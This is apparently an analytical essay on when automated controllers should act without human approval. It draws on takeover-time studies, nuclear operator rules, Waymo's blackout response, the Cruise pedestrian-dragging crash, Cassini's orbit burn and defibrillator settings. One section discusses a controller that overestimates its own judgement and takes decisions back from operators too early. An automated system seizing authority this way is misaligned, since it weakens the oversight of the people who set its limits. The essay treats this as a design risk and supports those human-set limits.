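Supporters reply that a fixed rule depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated, which makes them harder for other people to dispute. Suppose an owner forbids any shutdown without approval, even at the last safe moment and with a 30% chance that the alarm is real. That rule makes sense only if the loss from a shutdown exceeds the expected loss from waiting, which is 0.3 × 500 = 150 units. Horvitz similarly notes that a threshold set by hand implies a judgement about losses and benefits.

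The guesses also don't always need to be accurate. If there is a 30% chance of a real failure and a shutdown costs 10 units, shutting down at the last moment is right as long as the damage would exceed 33 units. An owner who can't say whether the loss would be 200 or 2,000 can still choose correctly. If a shutdown costs 100, the threshold rises to 333, and a disagreement over the size of the loss may change the decision.

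Poor probability estimates also cause trouble when they fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If the controller estimates 30% and the true probability is 3%, it should still shut down when the threshold is 2%. But if the threshold is 20% and the true probability is 15%, a controller that estimates 30% will lose 100 units to avoid an average loss of 75. Scerri and colleagues found that small changes to most of Friday's settings made little difference near the values they used, but elsewhere the best actions changed sharply. Calibration, which is how closely a controller's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, also affects when it should call a person.

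Estimates of response time are also weak because they usually come from ordinary days. Scerri and colleagues modelled each decision separately and acknowledged that a user who is sent many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them quickly. During the San Francisco blackout, a controller using Waymo's normal response times would have expected answers much sooner than they came.

### Disasters too rare to estimate

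Suppose a cooling fault has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting a main and causing a loss of 10 million units. The expected loss is 10 units, the same as the loss from a shutdown. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 100 units and the controller should clearly choose the shutdown. The decision therefore depends on a probability that no operator will see enough alarms to measure.

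A good safety record also can't rule out rare serious failures. Even if Friday's 700 or so meetings had all been independent tests without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 230. Expected cost is also the same for a certain loss of 10 units and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, although the larger loss might ruin the owner.

One reply is to give very large losses extra weight. Another is to set hard constraints, which the controller must obey whatever the expected benefit of breaking them. Friday's users could forbid or require particular actions and situations. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to consult them in particular circumstances. The algorithm first avoided anything forbidden, then met as many requirements as it could, and only then compared expected values. It also ruled out actions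 that might lead to a forbidden situation later.

A hard constraint can force the controller to act even when waiting would lose less on average. If the owner forbids the station ever to run above 90 °C, the controller must shut down at minute 25 even on the night when the chance of a real failure is 1%. It then loses 10 units to avoid an average loss of 5. The owner may accept this in return for certainty, but as with run-time assurance, the certainty covers only what the model includes. Scerri and colleagues proved that their algorithm has zero probability of entering a forbidden situation, given the model's probabilities for each event. But if the engineers included every remote chance of failure in the model, almost any action might lead to something forbidden.

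### A controller that judges its own authority

To decide whether to hand over a decision, the controller has to estimate how good its own would be. It will take decisions back too early if it overestimates the quality of its own decisions or underestimates the chance that the operator will answer. Such errors are hard to notice because the operator never makes the decision that would have revealed them. A fixed timeout is cruder, but errors in the controller's estimates can't change it.

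Part of the reply is that the controller doesn't have to supply its own estimates. The owner can take response times from call records and error rates from independent tests, decide how to weigh the harm of a wrong action against the harm of waiting, and prevent the controller from changing any of these. The controller then only does the arithmetic. This works for a pump with years of records, but less well for an assistant that is given new kinds of tasks every day.

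Limits set by people are the other safeguard. Mirsky and colleagues think users should be able to restrict an assistant without specifying its every action, and that a more autonomous assistant should still respect those restrictions. In Scerri and colleagues' experiments, combining ten constraints from all of Friday's users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in its model but still left it many choices, which it made using expected value. These results suggest that people could set the limits and the controller could choose within them.

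People can also set limits that conflict. An owner might forbid the controller to stop the pumps while anyone is in the tunnel they drain, and also forbid it to run them above 90 °C. If the cooling fails while people are inside, the controller has to break one of these rules. Scerri and colleagues' algorithm can detect such conflicts during planning, so the owner can decide before an alarm sounds which rule the controller should break.

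## How long a human answer really takes

A rule that lets a controller do only what a person can stop in time depends on how fast people respond. Drivers who take back control of an automated car usually do so within a few seconds. A nuclear control-room crew may need half an hour to diagnose a fault reliably. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, one of Waymo's responses to the city took almost an hour.

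### Drivers who take back the wheel

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), probably the largest meta-analysis of these takeovers, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In most of them, a volunteer sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. The volunteer often had another task, such as reading or texting. Then the car asked for help, or a hazard appeared on the road, and the researchers timed how long the volunteer took to brake, steer or press a button.

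The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because each figure is an average, this spread does not include the differences between drivers in the same group.

The slowest group had seen a 60-second countdown, so its members had little reason to hurry. Comparisons within experiments also show that drivers take longer when they have longer:

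| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available to respond | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no other task | +0.29 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| An audible warning instead of a purely visual one (few experiments) | −1.41 seconds |

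Distraction slows drivers much more when it occupies their hands. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the warning. A later meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, also found longer takeover times after activities that occupied the hands or blocked the driver's view of the road.

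Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies in a newer analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that drivers with more time respond more slowly, by about 1.8% for each extra second. But they found that urgent requests lengthened takeover times by 36.7%, whereas the older analysis found shorter times in urgent situations. Traffic also slowed drivers in the older analysis but sped them up in the newer one. Because the two analyses disagree about such basic effects, a designer can't safely predict one driver's response from a table of averages.

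Drivers who take over quickly can also drive worse. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second may not yet know what is in the next lane.

UN Regulation 157's ten-second wait is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but that average leaves out drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't establish how long a safe wait would be.

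*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles without calculating a new overall average. It reports that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In one of the reviewed experiments, drivers at 100 km/h had a median time of 3.5 seconds, but the slowest took 6.7 seconds, a difference of 3.2 seconds in which a car at that speed travels 89 metres.

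Simulator results may not carry over to the road. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which imply an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. Test drivers are paid to watch the road, which may explain much of the difference. Car owners who read while the car drives will probably be slower.

Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, takeovers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time was six seconds longer. They also found that requesting a takeover much earlier than that can make the outcome worse, partly because the driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

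### Diagnosis in a nuclear control room

A driver who looks up can usually see the hazard, but a reactor crew may face dozens of alarms with a single hidden cause and has to work out what has failed before choosing a remedy.

The best-known estimates of how long a human answer takes come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann set it out in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, a guide for the US nuclear regulator. The final edition, from 1983, gives two sets of values for a single abnormal event. Analysts first use the cautious set to find out which human errors could matter, then use the nominal set to examine those errors more closely.

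| Minutes since a clear sign of trouble | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed it: nominal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

These values cover only diagnosis, and carrying out the remedy takes additional time. If a second abnormal event begins at nearly the same time, the nominal model allows ten more minutes to diagnose it. The chance that the crew has not yet diagnosed the second event is then 1 in 10 after 20 minutes, instead of after ten.

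Swain and Guttmann based the curve largely on specialists' judgement, because real emergencies were too rare to supply the data. They gave it wide margins, so the estimate of 1 in 100 at 20 minutes could be as high as 1 in 10 or as low as 1 in 1,000. Other researchers later timed crews in simulators and drew curves from the results. But even simulator exercises can't confirm the smallest values, since showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 exercises without a failure.

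The curve also applies only to a trained crew already in the control room. At 25 minutes, it implies a failure rate of about 1 in 300, while the operator of the hypothetical pumping station fails in 1 case out of 10. A remote operator may be asleep, busy or out of contact, so the owner of an unattended site can't use the nuclear figure without providing a control room and a crew.

Safety analysts "credit" an operator action when they rely on it to keep a nuclear plant safe. Standards restrict this in the first minutes of an accident. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an edition of the American standard ANS-58.8, set time requirements that a design had to meet before analysts could credit an operator action. A revised edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), applied minimum response times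 to light water reactors, the most common type.

German practice uses a thirty-minute rule, under which automatic systems must control a reactor accident for the first half hour without help from the crew. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without any operator action.

These rules let a crew act sooner but require that the plant stay safe if nobody does. That requirement also gives the crew less reason to act on a hasty diagnosis. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misinterpreted a high water-level reading within the first few minutes and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, which contributed to the partial meltdown of the core.

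Nuclear regulators and supporters of the strict view agree that a safety case shouldn't rely on a person who has too little time to respond. Supporters of the strict view conclude that the machine must not act in that case, while nuclear regulators require it to act and leave the later decisions to the crew.

### Why milliseconds of delay say little

Waymo's robotaxis request advice from remote assistance agents when a situation is ambiguous. An agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, for example. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice.

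In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for details of such arrangements. Waymo replied in a letter dated 17 February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Data typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares this delay to the blink of an eye.

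The round trip therefore takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If an agent needs ten seconds to look at the scene and answer, the network accounts for less than 5% of the total. Moving every agent to the United States would save a fifth of a second on each answer from abroad. If a request first waits ten minutes for a free agent, the saving makes no practical difference.

Waymo makes the same distinction in its letter, separating this delay from the time needed to assign, review and answer a request. It says the average total response time is "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for the worst case, which Waymo didn't give. The average could be that short even if a few answers came very late.

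Network delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the investigation report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice. Tesla lets its operators drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, at which it moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Waymo doesn't use remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but nobody had used it outside training by the time of the letter.

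All the companies except Aurora and Tesla gave Markey's office figures for delay. The average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility put its worst case at 500. All seven companies refused to say how often their agents intervene. This is a more serious gap, because outsiders need that number to work out how many agents a company needs. If each of 3,000 cars calls once an hour and each call takes 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average. If each car calls four times an hour, the company needs at least 100 agents.

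Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor guide, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. This may well be true on an ordinary day. But it also means that we can learn little from the average request about the ones the car can't resolve, where response time matters.

A quick answer can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

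Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck's safety should not depend on a human answer. If no specialist responds, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This safe-stop view holds as long as the truck can find somewhere safe to stop.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

The power failure began at 1:09 p.m. on a Saturday, after a fire at a substation. The outage peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

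Waymo says its cars mostly coped, crossing more than 7,000 dark signals despite the backlog of requests for agents to confirm their choices. It accepts that late answers added to congestion, but blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of failed lights. The company then suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. A spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that most passenger trips under way at the time ended successfully. Service resumed the next day.

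The city's account focuses more on the cars that stopped. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

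City officials told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that Waymo's slow answers to emergency services and other city staff were unacceptable. Waymo apologised for the disruption, but its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. They also withheld the ratio of operators to vehicles, although Waymo had given the number of each for its worldwide service in a letter to Markey two weeks earlier.

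The two accounts count different things, so they don't contradict each other. A car that waited ten minutes for an agent and then crossed the junction could be included in both Waymo's 7,000 crossings and the city's 1,500 stalled vehicles. The city's figure is about half the fleet that Waymo reported for six American cities two months later, so some cars may have stalled and been counted more than once. Neither account includes how long a typical car waited, which would best measure the failure.

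Waymo responded by letting its cars decide more for themselves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was now sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by priority.

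In terms of the four views, Waymo replaced some human approvals with a wider approved envelope. Whether this made the cars safer depends on how often an agent's answer would have changed what the car did. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's own choice, the requests mostly added delay. If agents often corrected it, the cars will now make some mistakes that agents would have caught, possibly during a blackout, when pedestrians and other drivers are hardest to predict. Markey had asked how often human input altered a car's driving plan, but Waymo's reply contained no figure.

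### A queue that outlasts the surge

An invented example shows how fast such a backlog grows. Ten operators each handle one request a minute, so together they can handle 600 an hour. On an ordinary day they receive 100 an hour and are idle five-sixths of the time. Then a power cut raises demand to 2,000 an hour. In the first 30 minutes, 1,000 requests arrive and the operators deal with 300, which leaves 700 waiting:

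| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 233 | 23 minutes |
| 20 | 467 | 47 minutes |
| 30 | 700 | 70 minutes |

If demand then returns to 100 an hour, the operators clear the backlog at a net rate of 500 an hour. They need another 84 minutes to catch up, so a half-hour surge delays answers for almost two hours.

The monthly average would barely show this surge. Suppose it is the only one in 30 days, and the operators receive about 73,000 requests in that time. Nearly all of these take one minute, but the 1,140 that arrive during the surge or while the operators are catching up take 36 minutes on average. The average response time for the whole month is still only about a minute and a half, so a regulator who saw only that figure would have no reason to worry.

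Cars in the same city rely on the same traffic lights, and cars that run the same software tend to be unsure about the same things. An event that affects them all therefore makes many cars need help at once, which uses up the available operators. If the cars called independently, an average of 100 requests an hour would seldom rise above 130, so the company's planners might have thought six times the usual demand was a generous margin. A power cut that disables the traffic lights can also stop operators from getting to work or take down the mobile network that carries their answers.

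The company would need 34 operators to keep the queue from growing, and 24 of them would be extra staff for an event that happens once a month. Waymo's remedy is to reduce the number of requests. In the example, the cars would have to resolve 70% of their questions themselves to cut requests from 2,000 an hour to the 600 that ten operators can handle.

Sorting requests by urgency can help without adding staff. If 5% are urgent, only 100 an hour need a quick answer, and ten operators can deal with those almost at once while the rest wait. This works only if someone recognises the urgent requests correctly. For example, a car stopped at a dark junction may not detect an ambulance three streets away.

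Suppose the ten operators oversee pumping stations, and the power cut knocks out the cooling at hundreds of them. Each station can safely wait 25 minutes for an answer. Within 11 minutes of the start of the surge, the wait is longer than that, and every station that calls from then until the backlog shrinks will get its answer too late. The owner may have measured the operators' 90% success rate accurately, but on days when stations failed one at a time. A controller that needs approval to shut down would cost the owner 500 units at each station that isn't answered in time.

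The relevant figure is therefore the share of requests answered within the available time when the whole fleet calls at once. A company can't learn this from ordinary days, and waiting for the next disaster to find out could cause harm. Smart Cities Dive reports that, in a paper dated two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-authors proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such a drill could show how long the slowest requests waited and what each car did in the meantime.

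## When stopping is itself dangerous

A controller can stop and wait for a late answer only if a safe state exists when it needs one. Machines fall into four classes, according to when stopping is safe.

### Four classes of stopping

| When stopping is safe | Examples | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A rover on flat ground | Very little, as long as it has power |
| Only in some places | A road vehicle | Traffic, junctions and people nearby |
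| Only for a while | A drifting ship; a plant losing heat | The distance to shore; the time before the plant cools too far |
| Not at all | An aircraft in flight; a spacecraft braking into orbit; a patient who depends on a device | Serious harm follows if the action stops |

When stopping is safe only for a while, engineers can often calculate how long. A ship that drifts at 2 knots towards rocks 6 nautical miles away will reach them in three hours. An aluminium smelter can go without power for roughly four hours before the metal starts to solidify in its pots, and restarting them can take months. Stopping is still a sound fallback if a person can reliably respond within the limit.

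The class depends on the situation as well as the machine. On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore. About four minutes later it struck a bridge, which collapsed, killing six people who were working on it. In open water, the crew might have had hours to restore power.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which had nobody on board. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

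The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Cruise (2024), which had commissioned the work, released a partly redacted version of its report:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing against the signal; the robotaxi is already tracking her |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She has just landed in the robotaxi's lane; this is the last moment when braking could prevent contact |
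| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 miles an hour |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only whether either would enter the car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her, and it braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

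The car could then either make an emergency stop or stop in the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software determined from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, rated it less severe than a frontal one, and made the car pull over.

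A second error made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The car also failed to recognise a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its response, because the software treated anything that wasn't a large object or motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Cruise's designers did not similarly allow for uncertainty about where the collision occurred.

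Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. But the car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, and it was already dragging the pedestrian when they connected.

The case for waiting is strong because the car had far more time for this decision than for the first. No remote operator could have responded in the 0.78 seconds before the initial impact. Exponent thought the car might not have been able to avoid the impact either, while Koopman concludes from Exponent's braking calculation that it could have if it had responded immediately. But once the car had stopped, waiting would mainly have blocked a lane.

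A short wait might still have failed if the staff, whose video was slightly delayed, hadn't realised where the pedestrian was. But in interview notes that Cruise released, one of them reported seeing her thrown onto the car's bonnet and hearing the bumps, which should have been reason enough to keep the car still.

The car never recognised that a woman was underneath it. It eventually stopped because it detected that one wheel had turned a different distance from the others. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A simple check for abnormal motion limited the harm after a more elaborate diagnosis had gone wrong, which supports one of the main arguments for safe stopping.

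### What changed after the crash

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered the software in 950 vehicles. The company had changed the collision detection software so that, in the same crash, the car would have stayed where it was. It had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service.

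Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. A fault this rare might not appear in testing, but a large fleet would probably encounter it within a few years.

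NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of the US road safety regulator's investigation. Of the reports it analysed, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those were collisions, and three caused injuries. Cruise had ceased operations by then, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the update would have worked in a large driverless fleet.

### Cassini's arrival at Saturn

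Spacecraft engineers make an explicit exception to safe mode for critical events, which are manoeuvres that the craft has to complete on time, such as a landing or the engine burn that takes it into orbit. *Fault Protection* (1995), guidance from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes reaching a safe state the main purpose of a craft's automatic protection "except during critical event periods".

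When NASA's Cassini probe reached Saturn on 30 June 2004, it had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. The news site Spaceflight Now reported beforehand that if the burn failed or fell short, the $3.3 billion craft would fly past Saturn into a useless orbit around the Sun.

Radio signals took 84 minutes to travel between Cassini and Earth, according to CBS News' *Home Run For Cassini*. If the engine had failed at the start of the burn, engineers would have found out 84 minutes later, and a command sent at once would have arrived 72 minutes after the burn was due to end.

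They therefore prepared a critical sequence, which the craft could carry out without further instructions:

- Advance commands: engineers sent the last command several days before the burn, as Spaceflight Now reported, and the craft already had the whole sequence on board.
- Different fault responses: the sequence included routines for getting round problems that might otherwise have cut off the burn, according to Spaceflight Now.
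- Backup equipment: Cassini carried a second main engine, so it could switch engines and continue if the first failed.

NASA's software guidance allows a spacecraft with redundant computers to ignore one that fails during a critical event and rely on the rest. A spacecraft without a spare may have to restart its only computer, so its engineers need to design the event to leave enough time for a restart.

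The fourth view's threshold, the harm from stopping divided by the harm it would avoid, explains why the same fault calls for different responses. Suppose that losing the craft counts as 1,000 units of harm and a few days in safe mode between planets counts as one. Safe mode is then worthwhile if the fault has more than a 0.1% chance of destroying the craft. During the burn, stopping for good would itself do 1,000 units of harm, so the threshold rises to 100% and it is better to continue with a weak engine than to shut it down.

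Engineers had years to make this calculation in advance, so Cassini didn't need to make it at Saturn. When a helium regulator in the propulsion system began to leak during the flight, they changed how they pressurised the propellant and adapted the automatic responses to high and low pressure. The arrangement is therefore a good example of the third view. The burn succeeded on the first engine, so it did not test the switch to the second.

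Once a craft is in orbit, safe mode becomes useful again. *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, a JPL news release, describes a Jupiter probe that had entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since its arrival in 2016. Two of these events happened during a single close pass, and safe mode worked as designed both times. The craft could wait safely because it stays in orbit without firing its engine.

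### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and gives an electric shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping blood. The patient usually loses consciousness within seconds and can die within minutes, so a doctor elsewhere has no time to approve the shock.

An implantable defibrillator counts heartbeats and examines the heart's electrical signal to distinguish dangerous rhythms from harmless ones. For some fast rhythms, it first tries a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless. If that fails, or if the rhythm is too dangerous to try pacing first, it charges for several seconds and delivers a shock. Many models check the rhythm again just before the shock, in case the heart has recovered.

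For an implanted defibrillator, doing nothing is correct when the heart rhythm is harmless but can be fatal when it isn't. The device can also misread a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers, or electrical noise from a damaged wire, and give a painful, unnecessary shock. In the PRAETORIAN trial, published in 2020, about 7% of patients with a wire inside the heart had at least one inappropriate shock within four years, compared with about 10% of those with a newer type whose wire sits under the skin. The UNTOUCHED study, published in 2021, tested the newer type with more selective settings and found a rate of about 3% in the first year.

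Doctors can reduce unnecessary treatment by setting an implanted defibrillator to wait longer or to treat only faster heart rates. MADIT-RIT, a 1,500-patient trial published in 2012, compared conventional settings, which started treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 beats a minute, with two alternatives. One treated only rates of at least 200. The other waited 60 seconds at rates between 170 and 199, and less time at higher rates. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients with conventional settings had inappropriate treatment, including pacing, compared with 4% of those with the higher threshold and 5% of those with the longer delay. About 7% of patients with conventional settings died, compared with 3% of those with the higher threshold.

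Many fast rhythms end by themselves, so devices with conventional settings had been treating patients who would have recovered anyway. The trial shows that a machine that has to act without approval can still act too soon. It also shows that doctors can improve the machine's decisions by changing its limits in advance, even though they can't intervene during an emergency.

For some patients, the device's fallback must be to keep acting. If electrical noise prevents a pacemaker from detecting heartbeats, many models switch to pacing at a steady rate. The pacing may be unnecessary for a patient whose heart is beating normally, but switching off could kill one whose heart depends on the pacemaker.

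### Better places to stop

Supporters of safe stopping can accept that spacecraft and heart devices need other rules and still defend stopping for machines that can do it safely. The Cruise crash supports their case, because the car caused further injury by moving again after it had stopped. They could require a car that hits anything other than a vehicle to stay still until a person confirms that it is safe to move. That rule would have kept the Cruise car still without requiring it to judge where the impact was.

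Koopman supports a brief wait for remote help after any detected collision, even if waiting disrupts traffic. He would also forbid the car to move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a 2024 paper on the same crash, also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

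A car that hits a cyclist might come to rest on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle, where staying put would be dangerous. Stopped robotaxis have also blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way so quickly. The recall report doesn't include the number of crashes in which pulling over prevented a second collision, so it isn't enough to show that cars should stay still after every impact.

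The other remedy is a graded set of fallbacks. Cruise already had one for faults in its cars, with less driving allowed as the fault became more serious:

| Grade | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Finish the shift, then go for service |
| 2 | Full, within stricter limits | Finish the trip and return to the depot |
| 3 | Reduced | Pull over at a safe place by the road |
| 4 | Backup driving system only | Slow gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as junctions |
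| 5 | Main driving system lost completely | Stop quickly in the lane |

Supporters can argue that this is still a prepared response and that the controller doesn't weigh costs and benefits. Engineers choose the order in advance, and the controller takes the response that matches the fault.

But the controller also has to judge its surroundings. It can detect a failed computer by checking its own equipment, but to pull over safely it needs to know whether the roadside is clear. Cruise's separate response to collisions also depended on judging the surroundings, and it failed because the car was wrong about where the pedestrian and the edge of the lane were, which more grades would not have corrected.

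More grades also mean more testing. With 20 possible faults, ten kinds of surroundings and five fallbacks, there are 1,000 combinations to test. A new city may add surroundings that nobody tested. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo is expanding to 15 American cities and that its cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle".

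Engineers can limit the problem by choosing a cautious default for each uncertainty. If Cruise's software had treated every impact as frontal when its location was uncertain, the car could have stayed still without knowing where the pedestrian was. But this default would have applied only if the software had flagged the location as uncertain, and on 2 October it recorded the wrong location instead.

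### A pumping station that drains a tunnel

Suppose the pumping station drains an occupied road tunnel. Water reaches a dangerous level 15 minutes after the pumps stop, and people need 20 minutes to leave. If the controller orders an evacuation only when it stops the pumps at minute 25, the tunnel becomes dangerous at minute 40, but the last people don't get out until minute 45.

A graded fallback can solve this. If the operator hasn't answered by minute 20, the controller orders an evacuation, and everyone is out by minute 40. There are twenty false alarms for each real failure, but the operator dismisses 80% of them by minute 20, so only four would empty the tunnel. The owner can approve this sequence in advance, and the controller needs only a thermometer and a clock to carry it out.

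However, someone may be unable to leave. If a camera shows a person still in the tunnel at minute 25, the owner would probably want the pumps to keep running, even if that causes 500 units of damage. The controller must then predict whether the tunnel will be empty in time. If the camera misses a person behind a lorry, the controller may flood the tunnel while following its instructions correctly.

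Supporters of safe stopping could call this a graded fallback, and supporters of approved limits an envelope. Both groups would let the controller choose among approved actions based on its own reading of the surroundings. They would still disagree about whether it may run the pumps at half speed to keep the tunnel open to traffic, because that would continue the job instead of ending it safely.

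## Which risks can be handled from afar and which need a person on site

After a controller has stopped a machine safely, someone may still have to go there to repair it. Whether a site needs a person nearby depends on four questions, which the owner can ask about each fault that might occur:

1. Can anyone see the fault through the installed sensors?
2. Can installed equipment correct it?
3. Will the system hold safely until someone arrives?
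4. Does the task need hands, local judgement or legal authority?

If the sensors show the fault, installed equipment can correct it and the task needs nothing more, a remote operator can deal with it. So can the controller, if the owner has approved the action. Otherwise someone has to visit, and the third question determines how far away that person may be:

travel time + working time < time the system can hold

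An owner who can't satisfy this inequality has to station someone at the site, change the machine so that it holds for longer, or stop running it.

Faults that no sensor detects are the hardest to plan for, because nobody sets out to repair something they believe is working. Only routine inspections find them. Some tasks should also have a person on site even if a remote-controlled tool could do them. For example, a robot arm might be able to reconnect a high-voltage cable, but the rules may require a qualified electrician to check first that nobody is touching it.

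### A technician fifty minutes away

At the hypothetical pumping station, installed equipment can prevent the damage, but the technician arrives at minute 50, too late to do so. After an automatic shutdown, she still has 100 minutes to restore the cooling before the tank downstream runs dry. The owner should therefore ignore the technician when estimating how often the station will burn out, but include her when estimating how often customers will lose water.

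Fetching a part could use up the 100 minutes. If she takes ten minutes to find a broken fan belt and has to get a new one from the depot, she leaves at minute 60 and returns at minute 160, ten minutes after the tank runs dry. With a speed sensor on the fan, the operator could have told her which part to bring. She would still have to visit, but better sensors make it more likely that one visit is enough.

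Other faults at the same station need someone on site from the start. A slow leak under the floor may not set off an alarm, so an inspector has to find it. If water has reached the electrical cabinet, a person at the door has to judge whether it is safe to go in.

### Remote and autonomous reactors

Developers of small nuclear reactors want to put them in places where few people live. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, gives mines, oil and gas fields and isolated communities as examples. Fossil fuel is expensive to buy and deliver in these places, but a small reactor may not earn enough to pay highly trained operators to live beside it.

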